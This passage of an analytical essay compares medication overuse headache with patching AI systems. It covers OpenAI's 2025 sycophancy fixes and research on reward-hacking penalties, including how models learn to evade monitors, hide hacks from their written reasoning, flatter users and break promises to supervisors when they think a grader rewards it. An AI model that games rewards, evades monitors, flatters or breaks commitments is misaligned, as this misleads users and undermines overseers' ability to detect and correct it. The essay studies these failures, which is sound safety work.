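This design deals with regression to the mean much better than a clinic study. The researchers found the patients by screening, so most had not recently sought help in an unusually bad month, and natural improvement should have affected both groups equally. The trial also compared reducing the drugs with carrying on as usual, which neither Danish trial did. However, it was small, and patients reported their own headaches in interviews. Those who had just heard that fewer tablets would mean fewer headaches had some reason to notice an improvement. Even so, expectation would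 have to be remarkably powerful to account for an improvement of a week a month.

Another Norwegian study shows why the usual-care group matters. Its patients cut their painkiller use from 22 days a month to 6 over a year and a half, and Melchior and colleagues cite this as evidence that simple advice from GPs is very effective. The fall is impressive, but it does not by itself show whether the headaches improved or whether the advice was the reason.

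The apparent disagreement between the Norwegian GP trial and MOTS may come from their different comparisons. The Norwegian patients who didn't get the advice carried on as before, whereas every patient in MOTS started preventive treatment. Stopping an overused drug could help a good deal compared with doing nothing and still add little to a preventive, particularly if both treatments work on the same sensitised pathways. The patients also differed, as people found by screening a GP's list are likely to have headaches that are easier to treat than those of patients at a specialist clinic.

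### What it means that preventives work during overuse

Rocha-Filho summarises analyses of four antibodies against CGRP, used as preventive treatment in patients with chronic migraine who were overusing medication when the trials began. The antibodies reduced migraine days more than placebo did, which casts doubt on doctors' earlier worry that preventive treatment would fail until the patient had stopped overusing painkillers. Between 35 and 60% of treated patients stopped overusing, compared with 18 to 46% of those on placebo. The placebo figures suggest that when a withdrawal study without a control group reports success in half of its patients, many of them might have succeeded without the treatment.

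These analyses used subgroups of trials designed for other purposes. More recent trials have specifically recruited patients with medication overuse headache. *Efficacy and Safety of Erenumab in Adults With Medication Overuse Headache* (2025) compared two doses of an antibody with a placebo over 24 weeks. RESOLUTION, a trial at 76 clinics in 11 countries, combined the antibody eptinezumab with education about overuse.

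Everyone in RESOLUTION first talked with a trained clinician for about ten minutes. According to the protocol (Jensen, Schytz and colleagues, 2023, *Adding eptinezumab to brief patient education to treat chronic migraine*), the clinician explained the link between overuse and chronic headache, warned that stopping might make the headaches worse at first, and agreed a plan with the patient. The clinician advised patients to stop or limit acute medication, normally without tapering. Patients then received an infusion of either eptinezumab or a placebo.

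*Eptinezumab With Patient Education for Chronic Migraine and Medication-Overuse Headache* (2026) reports the main results for the 608 randomised patients. In the first four weeks, migraine days fell by 6.9 with eptinezumab and 3.7 with placebo. The difference of 3.2 days (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 4.2) is due to the drug. In *Efficacy and safety of eptinezumab in adults with chronic migraine*, Schytz, Jensen and colleagues (2026) followed the patients after the placebo group switched to eptinezumab at week 12. Between weeks 13 and 24, the two groups had 9.1 and 9.2 fewer migraine days a month than at the start.

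The trial tells us very little about withdrawal. Both groups got the same advice to cut down, so the comparison between them cancels out whatever the advice achieved. The 3.7 days in the placebo group combine the effects of the education, the placebo infusion and regression to the mean, and there was no group without education that would allow anyone to separate them. Schytz and colleagues conclude that eptinezumab with education works without first requiring withdrawal. This is fair as a description of the treatment, since nobody had to stop before the infusion, but it doesn't show that patients could have ignored the advice and done equally well. (Several of the trial's authors work for Lundbeck, which makes eptinezumab.)

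If a preventive works while a patient is still overusing painkillers, then overuse does not block it but may still be making the headaches worse. Similarly, an inhaler can help someone with asthma who smokes, even though smoking harms the lungs. To test whether overuse worsens headaches, researchers would have to randomise patients to stop overusing painkillers. MOTS and the Danish trial of three treatments come closest to doing this.

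The antibody trials provide good evidence for the opposite causal direction, in which more headaches lead people to take more painkillers. Patients who received eptinezumab had fewer migraines and then took fewer painkillers than patients on placebo, even though both groups had received the same advice. Because patients were randomly assigned to the antibody or placebo, the drop in headaches is the most likely reason for the extra drop in painkiller use. The rival explanation is therefore at least partly true. The tablets may still worsen the headaches, but the two would be correlated even if they didn't.

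RESOLUTION used a popular measure of success, counting patients as no longer having medication overuse headache once their days of acute medication fell below the threshold. By this standard, a patient who takes fewer tablets can count as recovered while having as many headaches as before. Withdrawal trials that use a similar measure will tend to favour withdrawal, so headache days are a better guide to whether the drugs were doing harm.

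### Whether patients still need to withdraw

Guidelines differ on the order of treatment. According to Schytz and colleagues, the European Academy of Neurology recommends education first, then withdrawal, with preventive treatment added if these don't help enough. Guidelines in North America and some European countries recommend starting education and preventive treatment together. The International Headache Society still advises patients to reduce or stop overuse, but says those taking an antibody, topiramate or botulinum toxin may not have to do so immediately.

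Rocha-Filho argues that stopping the overused medicine remains necessary. Between 40 and 65% of overusers who received an antibody went on overusing, and he asks whether more of them would have improved if they had stopped. He also notes that doctors treat other risk factors for chronic migraine, such as obesity and insomnia, even when a preventive works without such treatment. These points are reasonable, but his claim that subgroup analyses lose the benefit of randomisation is less convincing. If researchers define the subgroup by what patients were doing before the trial, chance still decides which of them get the antibody. The subgroups can't show whether withdrawal would have added anything, though, because nobody in them was randomised to withdraw.

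Critics give more weight to the harms of withdrawal. Patients have to get through the early worsening without the drugs that help. Scher and colleagues thought doctors underestimated this harm. If a preventive works as well without withdrawal, as MOTS suggests, there is little to justify withdrawal. Patients who fail to stop may also blame themselves for their headaches. A recent meta-analysis, *Anti-CGRP monoclonal antibodies for chronic migraine with medication-overuse headache*, also questions treatment centred on withdrawal.

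The two sides are closer in practice than this suggests. Rigmor Jensen, a Danish neurologist, co-wrote both the RESOLUTION papers and the review by Melchior and colleagues. Melchior and colleagues recommend antibodies alongside withdrawal, or when a patient can't withdraw at first, but find too little evidence to drop education and withdrawal altogether. Hardly anyone recommends unlimited triptans or opioids, or still insists that every patient must stop the overused medicine before receiving a preventive. The two sides still disagree about how hard to push patients to withdraw when their preventive is already working.

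This question is also separate from whether the drugs caused the worsening. If they did, a good preventive could still outweigh the harm and make withdrawal unnecessary. Withdrawal might also help patients whose headaches the drugs didn't worsen, for instance by bringing them into regular contact with a doctor who finds a better treatment.

### How strong the precedent is

It seems more likely than not that frequent use of acute medication makes headaches more frequent in some people with migraine. The Norwegian GP trial and the Danish comparison of complete and partial withdrawal both support this, and the animal experiments make it biologically plausible. The case is strongest for opioids and barbiturates. For triptans and ordinary painkillers, the average effect could be quite small, because the 720 patients in MOTS did about equally well with or without limits on the overused drug.

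The evidence does not support the stronger claim that overuse is the main reason most of these patients have chronic headache. A trial that randomised several hundred overusers to stop or continue, without a new preventive in either group, would test causation much more directly, but withholding preventives that work would be hard to justify.

Medication overuse headache is therefore a plausible example of a remedy that worsens the problem it relieves, but the size of the effect is uncertain. It should not be treated as an established law that AI systems can be expected to follow. Its history also gives reason for caution when judging a model that still misbehaves after many patches. Developers patch the worst models most often, so the number of patches would correlate with the amount of misbehaviour even if no patch had done harm.

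## Sorting fixes by what they change in an AI system

A patch can affect a model the way frequent triptan use may affect a brain only if it changes something that lasts, and many patches don't. A developer who notices misbehaviour can block the bad answer, tell the model not to give it, or change the training that produced it. The table lists seven such fixes, ordered from the closest to what the user sees to the closest to the origin of the behaviour.

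An output filter is a monitor that also blocks the responses it flags. A rollback puts an earlier version of the model back into service. A penalty in reinforcement learning lowers the score of any attempt that shows the misbehaviour, which makes the model less likely to repeat it. The times are approximate and vary by developer.

| Fix | What it alters | How fast it works | Can the developer undo it? | What counts as its dose |
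|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | The output, after the model has produced it | Hours or days, if a suitable detector exists | Yes, by switching it off | Share of responses it blocks |
| Line in the system prompt | The instructions | Minutes or hours | Yes, by deleting the line | Number and strength of such lines, and share of conversations that include them |
| Rollback | The weights, by swapping in an earlier set | About a day | Yes, if the newer version still exists | Number of updates it discards |
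| Fine-tuning on corrected answers | The weights | Days or weeks | Only by restoring a saved copy, which loses any later training | Number of examples, passes over them and size of each adjustment |
| Penalty in reinforcement learning | The weights, through the score | Weeks or months | Only by restoring a saved copy | Size of the penalty relative to other rewards, and length of training |
| Filtering of training data | Later training data, and so the weights of later models | At the next training run | For future models only | Share of the data removed |
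| Removing the reward or feature that caused the behaviour | The incentive, and so the weights of later models | At once for a feature, at the next training run for a reward | For future models only | Share of the total reward it supplied |

### Speed and reversibility

How quickly a fix can be made depends mainly on whether the model has to be trained. OpenAI uses the system message to tell a model when it must ask before taking a risky action, partly so that the company can change these rules quickly. However, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, explains that OpenAI also trained the model to follow such rules. The quick fix therefore relies on slower training done beforehand.

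Changing the model itself usually takes longer. An addendum to OpenAI's GPT-5 safety report compares the default model of 15 August 2025 with an update launched on 3 October. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and reports 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of what it wanted. Seven weeks is quick for such work, but very slow if people are getting harmful answers in the meantime.

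Deleting a line added to the prompt undoes that fix completely. Training is harder to reverse because nobody can cleanly remove the effects of one round from weights that later training has changed. Training in the opposite direction may bring back the old answers on the examples used but leave other side effects in place. Restoring a copy saved before the patch is more reliable, but it also discards every later improvement.

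A different drawback of the deepest fixes is that they do nothing for a model that has already learned the behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) recounts that GPT-5.5 had started training before the company discovered which reward had made its models mention goblins so often, so the company had to rely on an instruction in the prompt instead. A developer may therefore need a shallow fix for the current model even when it knows how to fix the next one.

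### What would count as a dose

Doctors count medication overuse in days of treatment a month, but this unit makes little sense for a system prompt. Conversations don't change the model's weights, so exposure doesn't add up however many times the model reads the same line, and the prompt's effect depends only on the instructions it contains now.

The idea of a dose applies more naturally to training, where each further example or penalised attempt adjusts the weights again. It also makes the rebound claim easier to test. If a penalty strengthens the tendency it targets, a larger penalty, or one applied for longer, should usually strengthen it more. If it doesn't, the developer has some reason to look for another explanation.

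Counting patches is a poor way to measure lasting change to a model. Suppose a company has added twelve lines to a chatbot's prompt and fine-tuned it once. That makes thirteen patches, but only the fine-tuning could have changed the model in a lasting way. A headache diary that counted triptans and cold compresses together would have the same problem, because only the triptans can cause medication overuse headache.

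### Which fixes could produce rebound

An output filter acts only after the model has produced its answer, so it can mask the model's underlying tendency but can't strengthen it. The GPT-5.5 report shows this masking unusually clearly, because OpenAI estimated how often the model would produce disallowed content without the company's other safeguards. For harassment, the estimate was about 0.056% of the model's turns in conversation. OpenAI expected users to encounter a lower rate, and the gap between the two rates is the share that the other safeguards mask.

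Masking of this kind can be very useful. Expert testers got dangerous biological answers out of GPT-5.5 itself, but the filters in the final launch configuration blocked every serious case the testers had identified and verified. Filters can also fail. The UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a single technique that got past the safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. This kind of failure is serious, but it isn't rebound, because the user gets what the model would have produced without the filter.

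The same reasoning applies to lines in the system prompt. A badly worded line can make answers worse, and ten lines may conflict with one another, but the damage ends when somebody deletes them. A rollback changes the weights only by restoring an earlier set. If misbehaviour increases after a rollback, the old version was worse than the developer remembered.

The remaining fixes produce new weights. Fine-tuning can teach more than the developer intended, as the mortgage examples did with the bank's chatbot. A penalty makes any behaviour that avoids it more likely, and concealing the misbehaviour may avoid it just as well as stopping. Filtering training data looks safer, but it could also make the problem worse. A developer that removes every conversation in which an assistant flatters someone may also remove those in which the person objects to the flattery.

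Even removing a harmful reward carries some risk, because what a model learns depends on how its rewards compare with one another. Suppose rewards for friendliness and high user ratings both lead a chatbot to flatter people. Removing the friendliness reward makes ratings a larger share of the total reward, so flattery could increase if ratings were the stronger cause. This seems less likely than rebound from a penalty, but developers can't rule it out just because the fix is aimed at the cause.

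Filters and prompts can also affect the weights indirectly if the answers they shape later become training data. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it fine-tunes models on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". It also trains on users' ratings of answers that the prompt and filter have already shaped. A prompt line could therefore influence a successor model that never sees the line. This influence may well be good, since the line should improve the answers, but the line's design would no longer guarantee that it is harmless.

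ChatGPT's memory feature is a smaller exception. It carries information about a user from one conversation to the next, and OpenAI found that it sometimes made sycophancy worse, though OpenAI had no evidence of a general increase. A habit could build up in the memory without any change to the weights, but clearing the memory should remove it.

In medication overuse headache, doctors suspect the acute drugs of doing harm. Prompt lines and filters look like acute drugs, because they work quickly, target the symptom and stop working when removed. But in AI, retraining is the fix that could cause rebound, and it looks more like preventive treatment. Anyone worried about rebound should therefore check how often a developer has retrained a model to correct its behaviour before looking at the length of its system prompt.

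### OpenAI's sycophancy episode in April 2025

In 2025 OpenAI used three of these fixes on sycophancy within about four months. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model pursues human approval above everything else, for example by flattering or agreeing too much.

#### What the update changed

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April, and finished the next day. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward in reinforcement learning based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

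The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that people in the trial were also more likely to return to this version each day, and that these results outweighed the testers' doubts. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, though Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a rival developer, had built such a test in 2022.

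The update was an attempted improvement with a bad side effect. It was not an example of rebound, because nobody had designed it to reduce sycophancy. It does show that one reward can weaken the effect of another that nobody has changed, which is a reason to test patches in combination as well as separately.

#### The prompt change and the rollback

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt. A comparison of the two versions published by Willison (2025) shows that OpenAI replaced an instruction to "try to match the user's vibe" with one to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee announced that the original system message had caused unintended effects and that the company had found an antidote.

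This diagnosis was wrong. OpenAI later confirmed that the phrase about the user's vibe had not caused the problem, and that the new wording was a temporary workaround. The mistake is easy to make because when a new instruction reduces the misbehaviour, the old one seems to have caused it. But a fix can work without addressing the cause, just as aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin.

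On Monday OpenAI began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o. The rollback took around 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, described the restored version as more balanced and said OpenAI had put too much weight on short-term feedback. Neither this account nor the longer one published on 2 May gives a figure for how much the prompt change or the rollback reduced sycophancy.

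A rollback can only restore an earlier version, and in this case the earlier version already had a milder form of the problem. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it dated from late March and was known inside OpenAI as GG. It was one of the "last couple of" updates that the chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly called too sycophantic. The company didn't go back further because GG was better at maths, science and coding than the versions before it.

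#### What OpenAI altered afterwards

Most of the changes OpenAI announced in May were to how it approves releases. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to the impressions of expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when a model's metrics were good. Consistent with that promise, the company has since cancelled the planned October release of a model, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Pearl (2026) in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. The model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes carried out tasks without asking permission.

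The next change to a model's training came with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal, in effect penalising flattery. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were less common than with the latest GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so these figures can't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

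GPT-4o itself was hard to retire. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew it when GPT-5 came out, then brought it back for paying subscribers after protests. Some users had become attached to its people-pleasing style. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT for most customers on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. Developers could still use it through the company's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

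#### Which steps treated the cause

The prompt change treated the symptom but left the weights as sycophantic as before, so anyone who ran the model without the new instructions would presumably have seen the full problem.

The rollback is harder to classify. It discarded all of the update's changes at once, so it removed the cause of the April surge without anyone having to work out which change was to blame. That is the great advantage of a rollback. But it did nothing about the sycophancy that GG already had. Because that sycophancy predated the April update, the thumbs-up reward that OpenAI introduced in the update can't have been the whole cause of the model's sycophancy.

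The new release tests are more like a headache diary than a treatment. They may lead to better fixes, but they don't correct any misbehaviour themselves.

Unlike a change to the prompt, the penalty in GPT-5 changed what the model learned, but it did so by adding a reward against flattery rather than removing the rewards that favour it. OpenAI said in its first account that it was revising how it used feedback to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it did not say in either account that it had dropped the thumbs-up reward.

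The sycophancy also had a commercial cause, which no change to a reward could remove. OpenAI released the April update partly because people liked it and came back to it more often. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. If a company keeps choosing between models partly by how often people return, sycophancy may well come back. That would be recurrence rather than rebound, and a developer who mistook it for rebound might remove a penalty that was helping.

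### The case for quick fixes

A symptomatic fix is valuable when finding the cause will take longer than users can safely wait. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in April 2025, which means at least 71 million on an average day. The prompt change began to protect them on Sunday night, but OpenAI did not complete the rollback until about Tuesday. Even a partly effective instruction was worth having in the meantime, particularly as OpenAI could write it in an evening and delete it afterwards.

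Fortune (2025) reported concerns that a sycophantic chatbot can reinforce people's mistaken beliefs about their health or finances. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. These cases can't all be blamed on one version of the model, and some of the people might have become ill anyway. Still, the cases make it hard to argue that a developer should leave a harmful behaviour in place while it looks for the cause.

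Doctors reason similarly about acute medication. A patient with a severe migraine needs relief today, and taking a triptan doesn't stop her from starting a preventive tomorrow. If anything, the argument for quick relief is stronger when the fix is a line added to a prompt, because it carries no risk of rebound as long as nobody trains a model on the resulting answers.

A more serious objection is that relief makes it easier to stop looking for the cause. The April episode gives some support to both sides. OpenAI began the rollback the day after the prompt change and set several teams to work on what had gone wrong. But GG, with an adjusted system prompt, remained the default model until August. During those months, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, ChatGPT continued to act as a yes-man for some people who used it for hours every day.

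A developer can reduce this danger by regularly testing the model with the quick fix switched off, much as OpenAI did when it measured GPT-5.5 without its other safeguards. If the model still misbehaves often without the fix, the cause remains and the fix is still needed. If it almost never misbehaves, the developer can delete the prompt line. Unlike a triptan, a prompt line can be used every day, provided somebody checks what problem it is masking.

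## Penalising misbehaviour during training and measuring what is left

OpenAI's penalty on flattery in GPT-5, like any penalty in reinforcement learning, relied on a way to detect the misbehaviour. No detector catches everything, so a developer can penalise only the flattery it detects. This affects what the model learns and makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the penalty worked.

### Why a penalty also rewards what the monitor misses

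Suppose a model makes sixteen attempts at one programming problem. An attempt earns a point if its program passes the tests and loses a point if a monitor flags it as a reward hack. Four attempts solve the problem and score 1. Six fail without cheating and score 0. The other six pass by exploiting a flaw in the tests. The monitor flags four of these, so they score 0, but misses the other two, which score 1.

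A common form of reinforcement learning compares each score with the group's average, here 0.375, and makes attempts that scored above it more likely. The algorithm uses only the scores, and the four solutions and the two undetected hacks are above the average by the same amount, so training reinforces them equally.

The penalty still helps, because without it training would have reinforced all six hacks. But it also lowers the group's average from 0.625 to 0.375, so training reinforces each undetected hack more strongly than it would have without the penalty. If the problem were too hard for the model to solve, only the undetected hacks would score anything, and training would reinforce nothing else.

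None of this requires the model to plan or hide anything. If a monitor tends to miss certain kinds of hack, those kinds become more common, much as an antibiotic favours the bacteria it doesn't kill. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor useful early in training may miss later hacks.

Visible misbehaviour is what the monitor flags, while total misbehaviour also includes what it misses. The share of real misbehaviour that a monitor flags is its recall. Leaving false alarms aside:

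visible misbehaviour = total misbehaviour × recall

In the example, the model hacks six times and the monitor, with a recall of two-thirds, catches four. If the monitor later catches only two, the model may be hacking half as often, or there may be masking, where the model hacks as often as before but the monitor's recall has halved.

### When the penalty reaches the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a monitor can read it. *Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) found that models being trained on coding tasks sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they intended to hack. According to the summary in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), Baker and colleagues also found that penalising such reasoning can fail to stop the hacking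 and can make the reasoning less open about it. Wong, Engels and Nanda add that later work found a similar risk even when the monitor reads only the final output.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has since shown how large the effect can be. It describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty on reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. During the run, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) quotes these results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum posts.

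Suppose there are 100 hacks at the start, of which about 11 are silent and the other 89 are discussed openly in the reasoning. If the number of hacks rose in line with the associated features, there would be 126 at the end. Of these, 36.4%, or about 46, would be silent, and about 80 would be open. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while open ones would have fallen by about a tenth. Even if the total had stayed at 100, silent hacks would have risen from 11 to 36.

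A developer who tracked only hacking-related terms in the reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. The number of openly discussed hacks fell much less, presumably because a hack still counts as open if the reasoning mentions it even briefly. The maximum share of hacks that a monitor relying on the reasoning could catch fell from 89% to 64%.

The run is good evidence of masking. In a comparable Google run that hid the reasoning from the scorer, the hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely reason the wording disappeared in the first run. But this comparison concerns what the model wrote about its hacks, and doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise. Hacking often increases during reinforcement learning without any penalty, as it did in Wong's experiments. To demonstrate rebound, Google would have to show that the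 solutions contained more hacking in the penalised run than in the comparison run.

A smaller exposure may do less damage. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally scored the written reasoning (also called chain of thought, or CoT) of several released models during training, and analysed the effects in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. It found no clear loss in how well monitors could use the reasoning to spot misbehaviour, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects that enough of this pressure would cause a loss. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, read a draft and says in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* that OpenAI changed the text to address Redwood's most important criticisms.

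The Google and OpenAI findings would be consistent with each other if the harm depends on the dose. They can't establish that it does, because the companies studied different models and measured different things.

### Testing stronger and weaker penalties

Wong and colleagues tested the effect of dose directly. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model that answered without written reasoning, on three tasks with flawed scoring. In a coding task, the model could replace the official tests with its own. In a medical chat, it earned half marks for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. When it wrote short biographies, the amount of detail counted double, so it could gain by inventing facts. The researchers ran each setup ten times, with the training problems in a different order each time, because results vary between runs.

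On the coding task, all ten runs without a monitor ended up hacking. The researchers then applied a penalty as large as the reward for a correct solution whenever a monitor flagged an attempt. One monitor was a larger language model acting as a judge, and the other was a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity. Most runs still hacked with either monitor. The models also finished with about the same coding ability they started with, far below what they achieved when the researchers removed the loophole.

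These results don't show that the penalties made hacking worse, but the share of runs that hacked had no room to rise, because every run without a penalty hacked. The medical chat is a better test for rebound because the researchers measured how often the model hacked, rather than whether a run hacked. There, the judge's penalty reduced hacking somewhat, and the probe's penalty made no difference. In the biographies, the reference text supported 9% of the model's claims after training with the judge's penalty and 11% after training with no penalty. This is a very small difference in the direction of rebound.

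#### Why the simple penalties failed

Part of the explanation is that hacking still earned more reward than honest attempts. To show when it would not, Wong and colleagues simulated a monitor that was right 90% of the time and made its mistakes at random. In the coding task, a correct solution earned 3 points, code that compiled earned 0.5, and a flag subtracted 3. A successful hack earned 3.5 points but was flagged nine times in ten, so it averaged 0.8. An honest attempt earned 0.5 for compiling and solved the problem about 35% of the time, which added an average of 1.05. False alarms subtracted 3 points one time in ten, or 0.3 on average. An honest attempt therefore earned about 1.25 points on average, more than a hack.

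The real monitors were less favourable to honesty. The judge was 86% accurate on a set of examples collected before training, but that figure includes honest answers it correctly left alone, and its recall was only 67%. With its recall and false alarms in the same calculation, a hack is worth 1.48 points and an honest attempt 1.45. The probe's recall was 51%, which makes a hack worth 1.97 and an honest attempt 1.26. Hacking therefore scored at least as well as honesty even before the model had learned to avoid either monitor.

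Detection then got worse, with the judge's accuracy falling by 43% over training in the three runs that the researchers examined for this. The accuracy of three other judges that had played no part in the training fell by 30 to 34% on the same runs, so a second monitor of the same type is a weak check on the first.

Average reward can't fully explain the results, however. A simulated monitor that was right only 70% of the time did at least as well as the real ones, even though a hack should then have earned about twice as much reward on average as an honest attempt. This is probably because its errors were random. A model can learn to produce the kinds of hack that a real monitor tends to miss, but random errors have no pattern to learn. A developer choosing a monitor should therefore consider how predictable its errors are as well as how frequent.

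#### What larger doses did

The researchers set the penalty at half, one or two times the reward for a correct solution, and varied how readily the monitor flagged an attempt. In some runs, the penalty also rose with the monitor's score instead of being all or nothing. They measured the dose as the average penalty relative to the rest of the reward during the first 20 steps of training.

Larger doses suppressed hacking better, with a correlation of −0.65 between the dose and the rate of failed runs. The researchers counted a run as failed if the model hacked or stopped giving useful answers. Light or infrequent penalties didn't reduce hacking at all. The largest penalties worked best, which is evidence against rebound, at least for this model and these tasks.

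Models trained against the probe avoided it more as the dose rose, though this correlation was weaker, at about 0.24. In the strongest version, which used a double penalty that rose with the monitor's score, 40% of runs collapsed, and the model gave only wrong answers, which the monitor did not flag.

The scoring helps explain this trade-off. An attempt that escapes detection avoids the penalty, which at the standard dose is 3 points, the same as the reward for solving the problem. At the double dose the penalty is 6 points, so avoiding the monitor is worth twice as much as a correct solution. At half the standard dose there is less to gain from avoiding the monitor, but a hack that the monitor catches still keeps 2 of its 3.5 points. A developer who borrowed the clinic's advice to stay below a threshold might therefore choose a dose that does not reduce hacking.

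One run is particularly worrying because it looked like a complete success. The probe was set to flag attempts very readily, and no hacking appeared. It flagged about 60% of attempts at the start, all of them false alarms, and almost none by the end. But on a separate collection of known hacks, its recall had fallen from 89% to 48%. The probe was the same throughout, so the drop came from a change in the model. If hacking had emerged later, the probe would probably have missed about half of it. A single run can't show how common this is, but it does show that a probe can become much worse at detecting hacking even when no hacking appears.

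#### What worked

Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. All unmonitored runs hacked when the model could initially solve 20% of the training problems, compared with 60% of runs when it could solve 49%. With the easier problems, hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training made almost no difference, which suggests that the easier problems did more than delay hacking. This makes sense if hacking spreads partly because honest attempts are so rarely rewarded. Unlike a larger penalty, easier problems make honest work more rewarding without increasing the incentive to avoid a monitor.

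Replacing the original judge, Qwen3 235B, with the more capable GLM 5.1 also helped, although tests before training wouldn't have identified GLM 5.1 as the better judge, because the two had nearly the same accuracy (86% and 85%). After training, models penalised by GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of test problems, compared with 12.7% for those penalised by Qwen3 235B. Training a probe on hacks from the coding task itself suppressed hacking, but models often still learned to avoid the probe when the training problems came in a new order.

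Dropping flagged attempts from training, instead of penalising them, prevented the internal changes that made the probe less effective, but some runs still hacked. It brought no benefit with the judge. Even when the researchers used perfect labels to remove every confirmed hack, four of ten runs went on to hack. Failed attempts at the same trick didn't meet the definition of a hack, so they stayed in the training data unpenalised.

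For the other two tasks, Wong and colleagues then combined easier problems with a more sensitive monitor. They also improved the judge or, in the probe version, dropped flagged attempts. In the medical chat, these changes cut hacking by about 22 to 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. Performance fell by 1.2 points with the probe and did not fall with the judge. In the biographies, the improved judge cut hacking by 86 points, to zero, but the improved probe cut it by only 9.

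The biographies also show that a hacking rate of zero can overstate the improvement. The researchers counted a biography as a hack if it was very detailed and the reference text supported less than 20% of its claims. The improved judge eliminated such biographies, but the text still supported only 32% of claims on average, compared with 11% with no monitor and 49% for a model trained without the loophole. The model was therefore still inventing more than it would have if the scoring had been sound from the start.

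Hu and colleagues replace the penalty with a method called GRAFT, which confines what the model learns from flagged attempts to a separate set of weights and deletes those weights after training. The monitor no longer affects the score, so the model gains nothing by evading it. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Cloud, 2026), the full paper on the method, reports that it reduced or stopped hacking in cases where penalties had taught models to hack undetected. These tests used simple monitors and small models, with between 135 million and 8 billion weights.

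Model size is also the main limit on Wong's results, which come from a single model with 4 billion weights. A larger model might avoid monitors more effectively, or it might solve enough problems honestly to have less use for hacks. The researchers also knew exactly which flaw the model would exploit. Production training contains flaws that nobody has noticed, and developers can't calculate a monitor's recall for those.

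### Two explanations for a fall in misbehaviour

Even perfect detection would not show why a misbehaviour had become less common. If a developer penalises flattery and every reliable measure shows that it has fallen, the model may have become less inclined to flatter people, or it may have learned that flattery lowers its score and avoid it for that reason. The two cases lead to the same behaviour as long as the scoring favours what the developer wants, but to different behaviour when the scoring changes or the model has reason to think that nobody is scoring it.

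In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, call the second pattern reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader, the process that scores it. To measure this, the researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demanded honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences.

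Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. With the early version of o3, the copy whose grader favoured finishing the task broke its promise 40% of the time, and the copy whose grader favoured honesty broke it 24% of the time. With the late version, the rates were 87% and 9%. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report.

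Much of the late version's honesty depended on what the model had learned about the grader, since the other copy started from the same weights and broke its promise nearly ten times as often. A developer who saw only the 9% would miss this and might think that the late version was the more honest of the two. The fall in sycophantic answers that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 could in principle be conditional in the same way, though these experiments don't show that it is.

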